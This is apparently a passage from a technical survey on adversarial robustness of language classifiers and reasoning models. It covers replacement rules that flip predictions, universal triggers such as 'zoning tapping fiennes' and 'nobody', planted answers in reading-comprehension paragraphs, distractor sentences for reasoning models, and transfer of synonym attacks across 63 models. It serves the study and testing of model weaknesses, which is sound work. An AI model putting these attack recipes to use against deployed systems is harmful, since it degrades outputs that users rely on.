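max over R of Σ_{x∈X} max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

SEA(x, r(x)) is 1 if the rule turns x into a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore the edited input's semantic score if the model's answer changes, and zero if it doesn't. The inner maximum counts each input once, however many rules flip it, and uses the score of its best paraphrase. Without it, the same failures could be counted again for each of ten near-identical rules.

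The program uses a greedy method because checking every possible set of rules is impractical. It adds the rule that increases the total most, recalculates how much each remaining rule would add, and repeats until it has B rules. There are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 rules from 1,000 candidates, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Here is an invented example with a budget of two, where the figures in brackets are semantic scores:

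| Rule | Inputs it flips | Value by itself | Value added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 (0.9), x2 (0.8), x3 (0.7) | 2.4 | – |
| B | x1 (0.9), x2 (0.8) | 1.7 | 0 |
| C | x4 (0.9), x5 (0.6) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The greedy method first takes A, which has a value of 2.4. B then adds nothing, because A already flips x1 and x2 with equally good paraphrases. The method therefore takes C next, which raises the total to 3.9. Ranking the rules by their separate values would have put B second, and the person checking the rules would have seen no new failures from B. If B's version of x1 had scored 1.0 instead of 0.9, B would have added only 0.1.

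This works well because the objective is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a small set always gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 5*, gives the example of sensors in a room, where a new sensor adds less when the existing ones already cover more of the floor. For a single input, a rule gains only the amount by which its score exceeds the best score so far. That best score never falls as the set grows, so the gain never increases. Summing the gains over all inputs preserves this property.

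Diminishing returns also guarantee that, after k rounds, the greedy method's set is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible set of k rules. In any round, adding all k of the best rules would close the gap in value between the set chosen so far and the best set. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from those rules add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more. The greedy method takes the largest gain available, so each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

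With a budget of two, the same formula guarantees at least 75% of the best value, so the greedy method can miss the best set. Suppose rule D flips y2, y3, y4 and y5, rule E flips y1, y2 and y3, and rule F flips y4, y5 and y6, with each flip scoring 0.8. The method takes D first (3.2), after which E or F adds only 0.8, for a total of 4.0. E and F together total 4.8, so the greedy set achieves 83% of the best value.

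Scarlett notes that no algorithm restricted to a practical number of calculations can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value in general, though the greedy method often does much better than its guarantee. A longer list also helps, since twenty greedy choices are worth at least 99.3% as much as the best possible four. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015) explains that diminishing returns also speed up the calculation. A rule's gain in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now, so the program can skip any rule whose old gain is lower than the best gain recalculated so far in this round.

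The guarantee applies only to the candidates and scores that the program already has. It doesn't help if a good rule never appeared in the paraphrases, or if an edit that changes the meaning is scored as a paraphrase. The objective also rewards the number of flips regardless of how many inputs a rule matches. On the reading-comprehension model, doubling the question mark caused 202 flips and the rule WP is → WP's caused 70. If the edited questions have similar scores, the greedy method will choose the doubled question mark first, even though its flips probably have more to do with fragile answers than with punctuation.

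### What the rules leave out

The paraphrase models of 2018 were inaccurate on long texts, so the method handled only single sentences. For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues edited only the question. Language models can now reword whole paragraphs, so a new version could probably drop this restriction. It would need new scores and a new cut-off, since the original cut-off, τ = 0.0008, is meaningful only for the original translation models. Anyone trying the method today would have to rebuild much of it, because the released code, *sears*, depends on TensorFlow 1.3 and PyTorch 0.2.

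Translation also tends to preserve sentence structure. The program's paraphrases that changed a model's answer differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for visual questions and 9.0 for reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for those written by crowd workers. One worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", a paraphrase the program did not find. Another used the picture to expand "How many suitcases?" into "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?". The program could not have added the shelf because it generated paraphrases without access to the picture.

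A better paraphrase model would find more of these failures, but the rule format would then limit which ones could be turned into rules. A rule replaces one unbroken stretch of text, with at most one extra word of context on each side. It can't change a sentence from active to passive or swap two phrases. Two small edits are also hard to capture if they are far apart. For example, the program found that "Today the graphics are crap" and "Today, graphics are bullshit" received different predictions. The shortest stretch that covers both edits runs from "the" to the last word, and hardly any other review will contain it, so this failure doesn't lead to a useful rule.

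Nie points out that the scheme doesn't cover adversarial examples made by adding or deleting sentences, which is how Jia and Liang had attacked reading-comprehension models. The rules also reflect the failures of one model, whereas *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) looks for replacement rules that fool almost all models.

### Rules that describe errors without editing the input

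Replacement rules only concern answers that were right before an edit. Models also make many mistakes on unedited inputs, and a program can look for patterns in those mistakes. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) did this for ViLBERT, which answered questions about pictures, and RoBERTa, which they tested on common-sense questions.

Gao and colleagues first recorded which held-out questions each model got wrong. They then described every question by a list of features, including the words in the question and the correct answer, the parts of speech and, for questions about pictures, the objects another program had detected. They added broader terms from the dictionary database WordNet, so that a question about an apple also had the feature "edible fruit". A rule learner searched for combinations of features that predicted an error with at least 60% precision.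 It set aside the errors those combinations explained and searched the rest again, up to 50 times. The researchers then tested each rule on a tenth of the data that the learner had not used, and dropped the rule if the model got fewer than 60% of the matching questions wrong.

According to one surviving rule, ViLBERT is likely to fail when a question begins with "what" and mentions a letter. The model was wrong on 82.7% of such questions. For example, it answered "white" when asked which letters were on some umbrellas marked "wwf". Another rule covers questions that begin with "what time" when the picture contains a clock, with an error rate of 90.7%. Gao and colleagues found 404 rules for ViLBERT, which matched 14.1% of its errors, and 81 for RoBERTa, which matched 60.8%. Individual rules can be very narrow. One had an error rate of 100% but a coverage of only 0.02%.

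These rules show where errors are common but don't establish why. Some turned out to describe faults in the scoring. ViLBERT did badly on questions that began with "where is the" and mentioned a fruit, but in one example it answered "table" when the expected answer was "on desk". A replacement rule is less prone to this problem because the model has already given the expected answer to the original question. Since only the wording has changed, a different answer is direct evidence that the wording matters.

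Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, looked for combinations of words that distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They analysed a model for Visual7W, the source of the visual questions in the 2018 experiments. Their patterns included "how" with "many", and "what" with any of "color", "colors" or "colour". The colour pattern shows that the model often gets colours wrong, while the replacement rule color → colour shows that some correct answers depend on the spelling. Neither finding implies the other, and a developer would want to know both, because poor colour recognition and an unfamiliar spelling need different remedies.

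Hedderich and colleagues also had to deal with redundancy. On artificial data with only a few true patterns, several competing methods returned thousands. Their method chooses the set of patterns that allows the shortest complete description of which predictions were right and wrong. A pattern that repeats what another already explains makes the description longer, so the method leaves it out, much as happened to rule B in the greedy example.

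Language models can now write the rules. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, collected invalid outputs from five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Code counted as invalid if it would not compile. They grouped the failures by error message and asked GPT-5.4-mini to write short Python functions that recognise each group. They kept a function only if it caught real failures and rarely rejected valid outputs from the same model. Like the 90% filter of 2018, this check can let through a rule that is not strictly correct, as long as it rarely makes mistakes in practice.

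A few patterns accounted for many of the failures. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, 20 functions caught 74.2% of its invalid outputs, and the three that caught the most accounted for 51.7%. One function, which looked for three operators that don't exist, matched 35% of the invalid outputs. This supports the idea that failures share causes, although inventing an operator is a different kind of fault from oversensitivity to wording. Finding the patterns also took more than one round. When Kim and colleagues blocked the errors they had found in a smaller model's TypeScript code, one type of syntax error fell from 260 to 7 in 500 samples, but another type of error rose from 23 to 51.

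The approach failed when there were too few errors to learn from. Gemma3-12B produced valid TypeScript 95% of the time, which left only 25 invalid samples, and the functions written from them caught 4% of its errors. Replacement rules have an advantage here because they start from correct answers, so a more accurate model provides more material to edit, though fewer of the edits may cause errors.

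A method can fail to find a pattern that exists in a model's errors, and having too few errors is only one possible reason. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this with school mathematics problems already labelled by skill. They counted a skill as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong, a looser standard than Gao and colleagues' 60%. Five skills met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, and one did for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Stringham and colleagues then checked whether automated methods could recover these known patterns from the examples. One method that prompted a language model came close, but an earlier method that grouped similar questions by their embeddings did not.

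## Counting errors across whole datasets

A rule can pass every filter and still cause few errors, so Ribeiro and colleagues also measured each rule's overall flip rate on a validation set, a group of examples held back from training. They did this for BiDAF, the fastText review classifier and the visual question-answering model, which chose from four possible answers.

| Model | Rule | Overall flip rate |
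|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (reading comprehension) | ? → ?? | 3% (202 flips) |
| | What VBZ → What's | 2% |
| | What VERB → So what VERB | 2% |
| | What VBD → And what VBD | 2% |
| | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% |
| | WP is → WP's | 1% (70 flips) |
| Visual question answering | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% |
| | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% |
| | color → colour | 2.2% |
| | ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% |
| fastText (film reviews) | is → was | 4% |
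| | movie → film | 2% |
| | film → movie | 1% |
| | this → that | 1% |
| | DET NOUN is → it is | 1% |

VBD marks a past-tense verb, ADV an adverb such as "where", and DET a determiner such as "the".

Together, the four visual rules made more than 10% of the correct answers wrong. Their separate rates add up to 11.5%, so if the combined figure counts each question once, the rules mostly caused errors on different questions. This is partly because the selection method favours rules whose failures don't overlap. Some questions still failed under more than one rule. For example, "What color is the jet?" got one wrong answer when "What" became "Which" and a different one when "color" became "colour".

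Some of the flips are more serious than others. When BiDAF saw "How long is the Rhine??", its answer changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000", which is plainly wrong. When "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" became "What's the oncorhynchus also called?", the answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", the second half of that fish's scientific name. The rule is → was changes a sentence's meaning, but "Ray Charles was legendary" is still praise, so a sentiment classifier should give it the same label as "Ray Charles is legendary".

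A rule's conditional flip rate is its overall rate divided by the share of correct answers it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many inputs each rule matched, so we can't calculate these rates exactly. For BiDAF, we can use the doubled question mark, whose conditional rate is also about 3%, as a rough benchmark. The contraction rule What VBZ → What's exceeds this benchmark if it applies to fewer than two-thirds of the correct answers, which is almost certainly true because many questions begin with "who" or "when" or ask about the past. If it applies to a fifth of the correct answers, its conditional rate is 10%, more than three times the benchmark. What NOUN → Which NOUN exceeds the benchmark if it applies to fewer than a third. Both rules probably expose specific weaknesses, but this comparison assumes that the extra question mark flips answers at about the same rate for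 every kind of question.

### Trying every word in every position

The results for replacement rules depend on which rules the program happened to propose. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem for single words by testing every word in the classifier's vocabulary of about 30,000. They used BERT classifiers that sorted news items into four topics or film reviews into positive and negative. For each sentence that a classifier labelled correctly, they substituted each vocabulary word w for each word of the sentence in turn. They counted w as flipping the sentence if any of these replacements made the label wrong.

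They call the result the word's single-word flip capability:

κ(w) = sentences that w flips from at least one position / all correctly classified sentences

The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which no position produces a flip. It equals one minus the average κ. For example, suppose there are four sentences and three words. The first word flips three of the sentences, the second flips one and the third flips none, so their κ values are 75%, 25% and 0%, with an average of 33%. Eight of the twelve pairs produce no flip, so ρ is 67%.

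The average news item is 43 words long and has about 1.3 million edited versions. On one graphics processor, the exhaustive test of roughly 1,000 sentences took 197 hours for news and 115 hours for reviews.

| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of words flip at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| The average word flips | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| The top 0.1% of words flip up to | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Robustness ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

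These numbers support both hypotheses about failures. The top 0.1% is about thirty words, and the strongest of them flip around four times as many news items as the average word does. If every word had a true κ of 9.1%, chance differences over 1,000 sentences would raise the highest measured κ among 30,000 words to only about 13%. Luck can't explain the gap, so the news classifier has some concentrated weaknesses.

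But the thirty strongest words account for less than half a percent of all successful pairings of a word with a news item. Making all thirty harmless would raise ρ only from 90.9% to about 90.94%. Nearly all of the measured weakness is spread across other words, almost any of which can flip the model's prediction for some sentences when substituted at some position.

κ does not reveal whether the same few fragile sentences give way to every word. The attack that Xu and colleagues built from these measurements provides a clue. It could put any one of the 50 strongest words anywhere in a sentence, and it flipped 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the reviews that the classifier had got right in the test data. Since no single word comes close to those totals, the strong words must work on partly different sentences.

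κ is not the flip rate of a replacement rule, for three reasons. One is that the position is free. A word that flips a 43-word sentence from one position counts as much as a word that flips it from all 43. With the position picked at random, the average word's flip rate on news could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 9.1%.

A word tested for κ can also replace any word in the sentence, including the most informative one, whereas the rule film → movie always removes "film". If "table" replaces the only negative word in a hostile review, little evidence for the negative label remains. This probably explains part of the 12.4% that nearly every word achieves on reviews.

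Finally, κ does not account for meaning or fluency. Xu and colleagues added checks for both to their attack, and human annotators judged that the correct label still applied to 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews. Without the checks, these proportions would presumably be lower. Romanou and colleagues required the expected answer to stay the same and also compared embeddings of the original and edited texts, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 (identical texts score 1).

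Xu and colleagues measured κ on sentences from the training set, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They also used a faster method that estimates which substitutions are most likely to cause a flip and tests those first. This method misses some flips, so it slightly overstates robustness. It gave 91.5% for news and 86.4% for reviews on training sentences, and 90.1% and 77.2% on test sentences. For reviews, the average word therefore flipped about 23% of test sentences, compared with about 14% of training sentences.

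### Triggers that apply to any input

A universal trigger is a fixed string of words added to the beginning or end of every input. Its coverage is 100%, so its overall and conditional flip rates are the same. To find triggers, Wallace and colleagues started with a filler such as "the the the". They used gradients averaged over a batch of inputs to pick replacement words that would push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, then repeated this with new batches.

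One search looked for a trigger phrase that would make a sentiment model fail, without using words that express sentiment. It found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. No user would type this by accident, so the trigger is useful mainly for analysing the model.

The triggers for the entailment dataset SNLI were more informative because they pushed predictions in consistent directions. Adding "nobody" at the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of entailment pairs as contradictions, and adding "championship" made it label 98.4% of them as neutral. A model that was only fragile in general would not make such uniform errors. Across three models, the five best triggers for each class lowered accuracy by an average of 89 to 90 percentage points on entailment pairs and 64 to 81 points on neutral pairs, but only 8 to 19 points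 on contradictions.

Wallace and colleagues traced much of this to the training data with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

"Nobody" had the highest score for contradiction of any word in SNLI. The researchers then chose words from the top of the list instead of running the gradient search. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" left one model with between 1% and 4% accuracy on entailment pairs, so counting words in the dataset was enough to predict which words would make the model fail.

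They suspect that triggers had less effect on contradictions because the models treat heavy word overlap between the two sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap, since the words it would need to repeat differ from pair to pair.

Results with ordinary words weaken part of this case. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the entailment experiment with the 2019 code and tried one or two hand-picked words. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 91% to 5% with "except" and to 20% with "spaghetti". A word can therefore cause a near-total collapse without a strong link to the wrong label. "Spaghetti" also raised accuracy on contradictions from 80% to 90%, so it seems to push predictions away from entailment in general.

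This habit makes some sense, because if the second sentence mentions spaghetti and the first doesn't, the second usually doesn't follow from the first. But only "nobody" leads to a prediction of contradiction for almost every pair.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also searched for more natural triggers for sentiment models, but allowed words that express sentiment, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Those words would also make a favourable review seem less favourable to a human reader, so the resulting errors are weak evidence of oversensitivity. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) encountered the same problem in fact-checking. Its triggers lowered a model's F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by 0.264, but triggers were less effective when the search also had to preserve the correct verdict on each claim.

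### Planting an answer in the paragraph

For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues put a trigger containing a false answer at the start of each paragraph. For "where" questions, for example, the false answer was "new york", and they used a search to choose the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the BiDAF model returned exactly the false answer. As a control, they inserted the false answer alone.

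| Question type | Number of questions | Planted answer alone | Answer with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the trigger words. For "when" questions, it is only about 15 points, because the model already picks a bare date more than a quarter of the time. For "where" questions, it is about 30 points. These figures include questions that BiDAF originally got wrong, so they are not flip rates.

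The particular answer hardly mattered, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and leaving the other words unchanged raised the success rate slightly, to 49.2%. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF evidently relied heavily on matching the type of answer to the question word and made too little use of the rest of the question.

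Word counts explained much less here than they did for SNLI. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to a "why" question. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers by randomly combining strongly associated words, the best of twenty attempts was only slightly better than the planted answer alone, and it never worked for "why" questions. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the words of the "why" trigger cut its average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%. A replacement rule based on individual word associations would not have revealed this weakness.

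### Triggers on newer models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would make reasoning models fail at mathematics when added to any problem. They chose three: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?". They tested these on 225 problems with two models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs.

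They report that the triggers tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. However, the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer. Three attempts at an unedited problem would also produce more errors than one. If 1.5% is the chance of error in a single attempt, at least one of three independent attempts will fail

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would make the chance figures lower, so the triggers may have had some effect. The tripling alone is not evidence of one.

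The individual triggers also had modest effects, multiplying R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If those numbers follow the order in which the paper introduces the triggers, the cat sentence had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. An error rate of 1.5% is only three or four problems out of 225.

The other two triggers are not clearly irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the $25,000 in ten months, so the correct monthly revenue is $4,000. When the advice about saving was added to the problem, the model's answer changed to $4,625. Kim would need that revenue if she saved 20% of her monthly profit and used the rest to recover the $25,000 (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). The model appears to have treated the advice as part of the problem, as a person might.

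There is better evidence that irrelevant text still does harm in general. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. This average shows that distraction remains a problem, but not that one fixed sentence works on every input. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. None of these studies reran the 2019 entailment triggers on a current leading model.

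### Comparing a rule with harmless edits

Tran also lists twelve examples in which a minor slip, such as a doubled space, a typo or a word confused with another, made a correct answer wrong. A separate language model judged every edited question equivalent to the original. The doubled space increased the token count but the confused word did not change it, so the errors had no single obvious cause.

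*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore compare the effect of any edit with the effects of benign ones, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. Its main control is a paraphrase of the original prompt, written by a language model that is asked to change about the same fraction of tokens as the edit did. Without this matching, a one-word edit might look harmless only because the control changed half the sentence.

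Suppose a model correctly answered 800 of the inputs that a replacement rule matches. The rule flips 40 of them (5%), a harmless edit flips 24 (3%), and 14 inputs appear in both groups. That leaves 26 that only the rule flipped and 10 that only the harmless edit flipped. If the two edits were equally damaging, each group would contain about 18 of these 36 inputs, with a standard deviation of 3. A split of 26 to 10 is unlikely to be chance, so the model probably has a weakness specific to this replacement. But the rule flips only 2 percentage points more inputs than the harmless edit, which is less than half of its 5% flip rate.

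*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses the definition of a flip given earlier, and its data is well suited to conditional rates. The edit replaces the characters' names in 341 of the 677 pairs of school mathematics problems and rewrites number formats, such as "60%" to "60 percent", in the other 336. Every problem contains something for its edit to change, so inputs the edit doesn't match can't dilute the rate. Applying both edits to the same problems would also let the name change serve as a control for the number format change.

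The best control depends on the claim being tested. In an experiment on GPT-2 (2019), *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) paired each adversarial word substitution with a random one at the same position. This control suits a claim about high-κ words because it separates the effect of the chosen word from the effect of disturbing that part of the text. The same control would be too lenient for a rule such as color → colour. A random word usually damages the sentence, so the rule could do less harm than the random word and still expose a real fault in the model.

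Reasoning models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some apparent flips would occur without any edit. Rajeev and colleagues allowed for this by running the unedited problems repeatedly, but they did not compare their triggers with other added sentences.

### Testing selected rules on fresh data

Rules selected for causing many flips look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 candidate rules each apply to 200 correct answers and each have a true flip rate of 3%. They flip six answers on average, but by chance the rule with the most flips will typically flip about 15, an apparent rate of 7.5%. On 200 new answers, that rule would flip about six.

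Ribeiro and colleagues used validation data both to select their rules and to count the flips, so their published rates are probably somewhat too high. For BiDAF, the overestimate can't be very large. The 202 flips from the doubled question mark would vary by about 14 either way between samples of questions, and the 70 flips from WP is → WP's by about eight. Even a chance overcount three times that size would account for only about 25 of the 70. Ribeiro and colleagues give no counts for the visual and sentiment rules, and a rate based on a handful of flips would be much less reliable.

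Testing on fresh data reveals such exaggeration after the search is over. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) proposes using decoys to calibrate the search itself. A developer could add decoy replacement rules that have no plausible connection to a fault and put them through the same selection as the real candidates. If the decoys survived about as often as the real candidates, the surviving rules would deserve little trust.

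The main studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Rate on matching inputs | Comparison with other edits | Data not used to find the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | No, overall rates only | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, but at the most damaging position | Yes, with every other word in the vocabulary | For average robustness, but not for individual words |
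| Wallace and colleagues, entailment | Yes | Only in the later work by Arockiaraj and colleagues | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues, reading comprehension | Yes, but including answers that were already wrong | Yes, with the planted answer alone | Yes |
| Rajeev and colleagues | Yes | Only with repeated runs of unedited problems | Yes |

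## Whether rules carry over to other models

Transfer is the degree to which edits found to cause errors in one model also cause errors in another. Testing a rule on fresh data shows whether it works on new inputs, but not why the model fails. The cause may be specific to that model, such as the random values its training started from. If the rule also breaks models that other people built separately, the cause is probably something the models share, such as their training data or the way they split text into pieces.

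Testing a rule on a second model can help locate the cause of an error, but the conclusion depends on what the two models have in common. Two training runs of one design on one dataset differ only in their random starting values. If a rule works on both runs but not on other designs, the design may be the cause. If it works on many designs trained on the same data, the data is the more likely cause. If it works even on models trained on different data, the pattern probably isn't specific to one dataset.

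A high transfer rate is evidence of a shared fault only if the edits preserve meaning, because every competent model should change its prediction when an edit changes the right answer.

### Failures shared by 63 classifiers

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues trained 63 classifiers on each of two datasets, one of news articles on four topics and the other of positive and negative film reviews. Sixty were either LSTMs, which read a text word by word while updating a memory, or convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short runs of words. They varied in depth and in whether their input was words, characters or both. Some of the word-based ones started from random word vectors, and others from published vectors such as GloVe. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, pretrained models released in 2018 and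 2019.

The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts on each model by replacing words with dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech. They chose replacements using either a greedy search or a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts and combines the most promising. They then took 500 of the edited texts that had fooled each model and tested them on the other models.

Some models are easier to fool than others, so the raw rates are hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues therefore measured a base rate for each target model, which is how often examples found on a second training run of the same model fool it, and subtracted it from the raw rate. Suppose examples found on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B, C falls 20 points short for A and only 10 points short for B, so C seems to have more in common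 with B. The table shows how many percentage points transfer fell short of the base rate when the two models differed in one respect.

| Difference between the models | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, characters or both) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
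| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, so the ranking looks reliable. The sizes of the differences look less reliable. With the genetic search, even a change of tokenization led to a drop of only 3 to 5 points.

One of their examples suggests why tokenization matters so much. They took a news item that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" and measured how far each synonym for "Storage" lowered the log-probability of the correct topic. In one word-based model, "depot" lowered it by 6.38, while "entrepot", "storehouse" and three other synonyms each lowered it by exactly 4.14, probably because the model had no vectors for those five and treated them all as the same unknown word. In a character-based model, which reads words letter by letter, the effects were smaller and differed from word to word. Word-based models trained on the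 same articles lack the same words, so they fail on the same substitutions.

Many failures were nevertheless specific to one model. Two training runs of one convolutional network shared 69% of these failures, and two runs of one bidirectional LSTM shared 53%. The rest must depend on the random start, much as in the image experiments of Crawford and colleagues. Across all source and target model types, an average of 35% of the news articles edited by the greedy search transferred. This figure somewhat overstates how often an edit flipped both models' predictions, because it appears to count articles that the second model would have misclassified without any edit.

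Examples from the BERT family also fooled LSTMs more often (36% of the time) than examples from LSTMs fooled the BERT family (19%). Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models used more of the words in a text to make their predictions, while most other models relied on a few keywords. Replacing a keyword is therefore enough to fool an LSTM but not BERT.

### Rules from an ensemble of six models

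If a third of one model's failures transfer, an edit that fools several different models at once should transfer better. Yuan and colleagues combined models into an ensemble by averaging their scores. To choose the members, they used another genetic algorithm, which rated a candidate set S by

f(S) = average over targets t of { max over s in S of [ min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ] }

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of examples found on model s with attack a that also fool model t. A set scores well if every target has at least one member whose examples transfer to it under both search methods, so adding a model similar to one already in the set helps little. The gains became small beyond six members. In one news experiment, the set of six contained LSTMs, convolutional networks and RoBERTa, with several kinds of input.

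They then used the ensemble to score replacement rules. Each rule belongs to a class, so "replace w with ŵ in positive reviews" is a separate rule from the same replacement in negative reviews. For every training text x with the correct label y, the program replaces one word w with a permitted substitute ŵ, which gives x̂. It compares the ensemble's scores g before and after:

h(y, w → ŵ) = average of { [g(x; y) − g(x̂; y)] + Σ_{z≠y} [g(x̂; z) − g(x; z)] }

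The first part is the fall in the correct label's score, and the second is the total rise in the other labels' scores. Suppose a replacement in a business article lowers the score for "business" from 4.0 to 2.5, raises the score for "technology" from 1.0 to 1.6 and doesn't change the other two topics' scores. That article contributes 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. If the only other business article containing the word contributes 0.3, the rule scores 1.2, the average of the two.

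To attack a new text, the program looks up its correct label, makes the replacement with the highest score, and repeats this with the remaining words, changing up to 30% of the words in the text. It never queries the target model. Replacing only "cut" with "contract" in an article about lawmakers' decision to cut NASA's budget fooled all 63 models.

The table compares these rules with searches that query the target repeatedly for every text. The word-count rules come from a simpler method that uses no model.

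| Texts and target | Ensemble rules | Word-count rules | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

Across all models, the greedy search needed an average of 176 queries per news article and the genetic search needed 381. A fixed list of rules did as well as the greedy search on news, which is strong evidence that the models share weaknesses. The rules' average success rate over 63 models includes the six in the ensemble, but even if the rules had fooled those six every time, the success rate on the other 57 would still be about 66% for news.

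BERT was much harder to fool with the rules, although the ensembles often included its close relative RoBERTa. The genetic search still succeeded against BERT on 65.5% of news articles and 92.8% of reviews, so the shared rules missed many of its failures.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the whole process for entailment, using the SNLI sentence pairs, and tested the rules on three models not used in that process. The rules succeeded 72.4% of the time on ESIM, 73.8% on a decomposable attention model and 68.4% on XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019. TextFooler, a search method that made about 24 queries per pair, reached 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%. XLNet was only slightly more resistant than the older models, so pretraining does not always protect a model as much as it seemed to protect BERT on news.

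These rates are much higher than a replacement rule's overall flip rate for two reasons. First, the method edits more words. Thirty percent of a 20-word review is six words, and thirty percent of a 43-word news item is about thirteen, while a rule such as film → movie changes one word and leaves most texts unchanged. Second, the published rates are for the whole list of rules together, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how well any single rule transferred.

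The other is the use of the correct label. Developers testing a model usually have labelled data, so this is not a practical obstacle. But using the label means every replacement pushes the prediction away from the right answer. If film → movie were applied to all reviews regardless of their labels, it would push some predictions towards the right answer and others away from it. Some replacements, such as average → mediocre, are also questionable as synonyms.

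### How much word counts explain

The word-count rules test whether associations in the training data are enough to produce the same errors. They use pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association with which Wallace and colleagues traced their triggers to SNLI. Yuan and colleagues replaced the ensemble's scores with PMI values:

h(y, w → ŵ) = [PMI(w, y) − PMI(ŵ, y)] + Σ_{z≠y} [PMI(ŵ, z) − PMI(w, z)]

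Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those containing w are. Then w has a PMI of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 with "positive" and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 with "negative". If the substitute ŵ is equally common in both kinds of review, both of its PMIs are zero. The rule w → ŵ then scores 0.59 + 1.61 = 2.20 for positive reviews.

With two labels, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between two odds. The odds that a review is positive are 9 to 1 if it contains w and 1 to 1 if it contains ŵ, so the score is log 9 = 2.20. It plays the same role as the difference between two word weights in the averaging classifier, but it comes from counting words instead of training a model.

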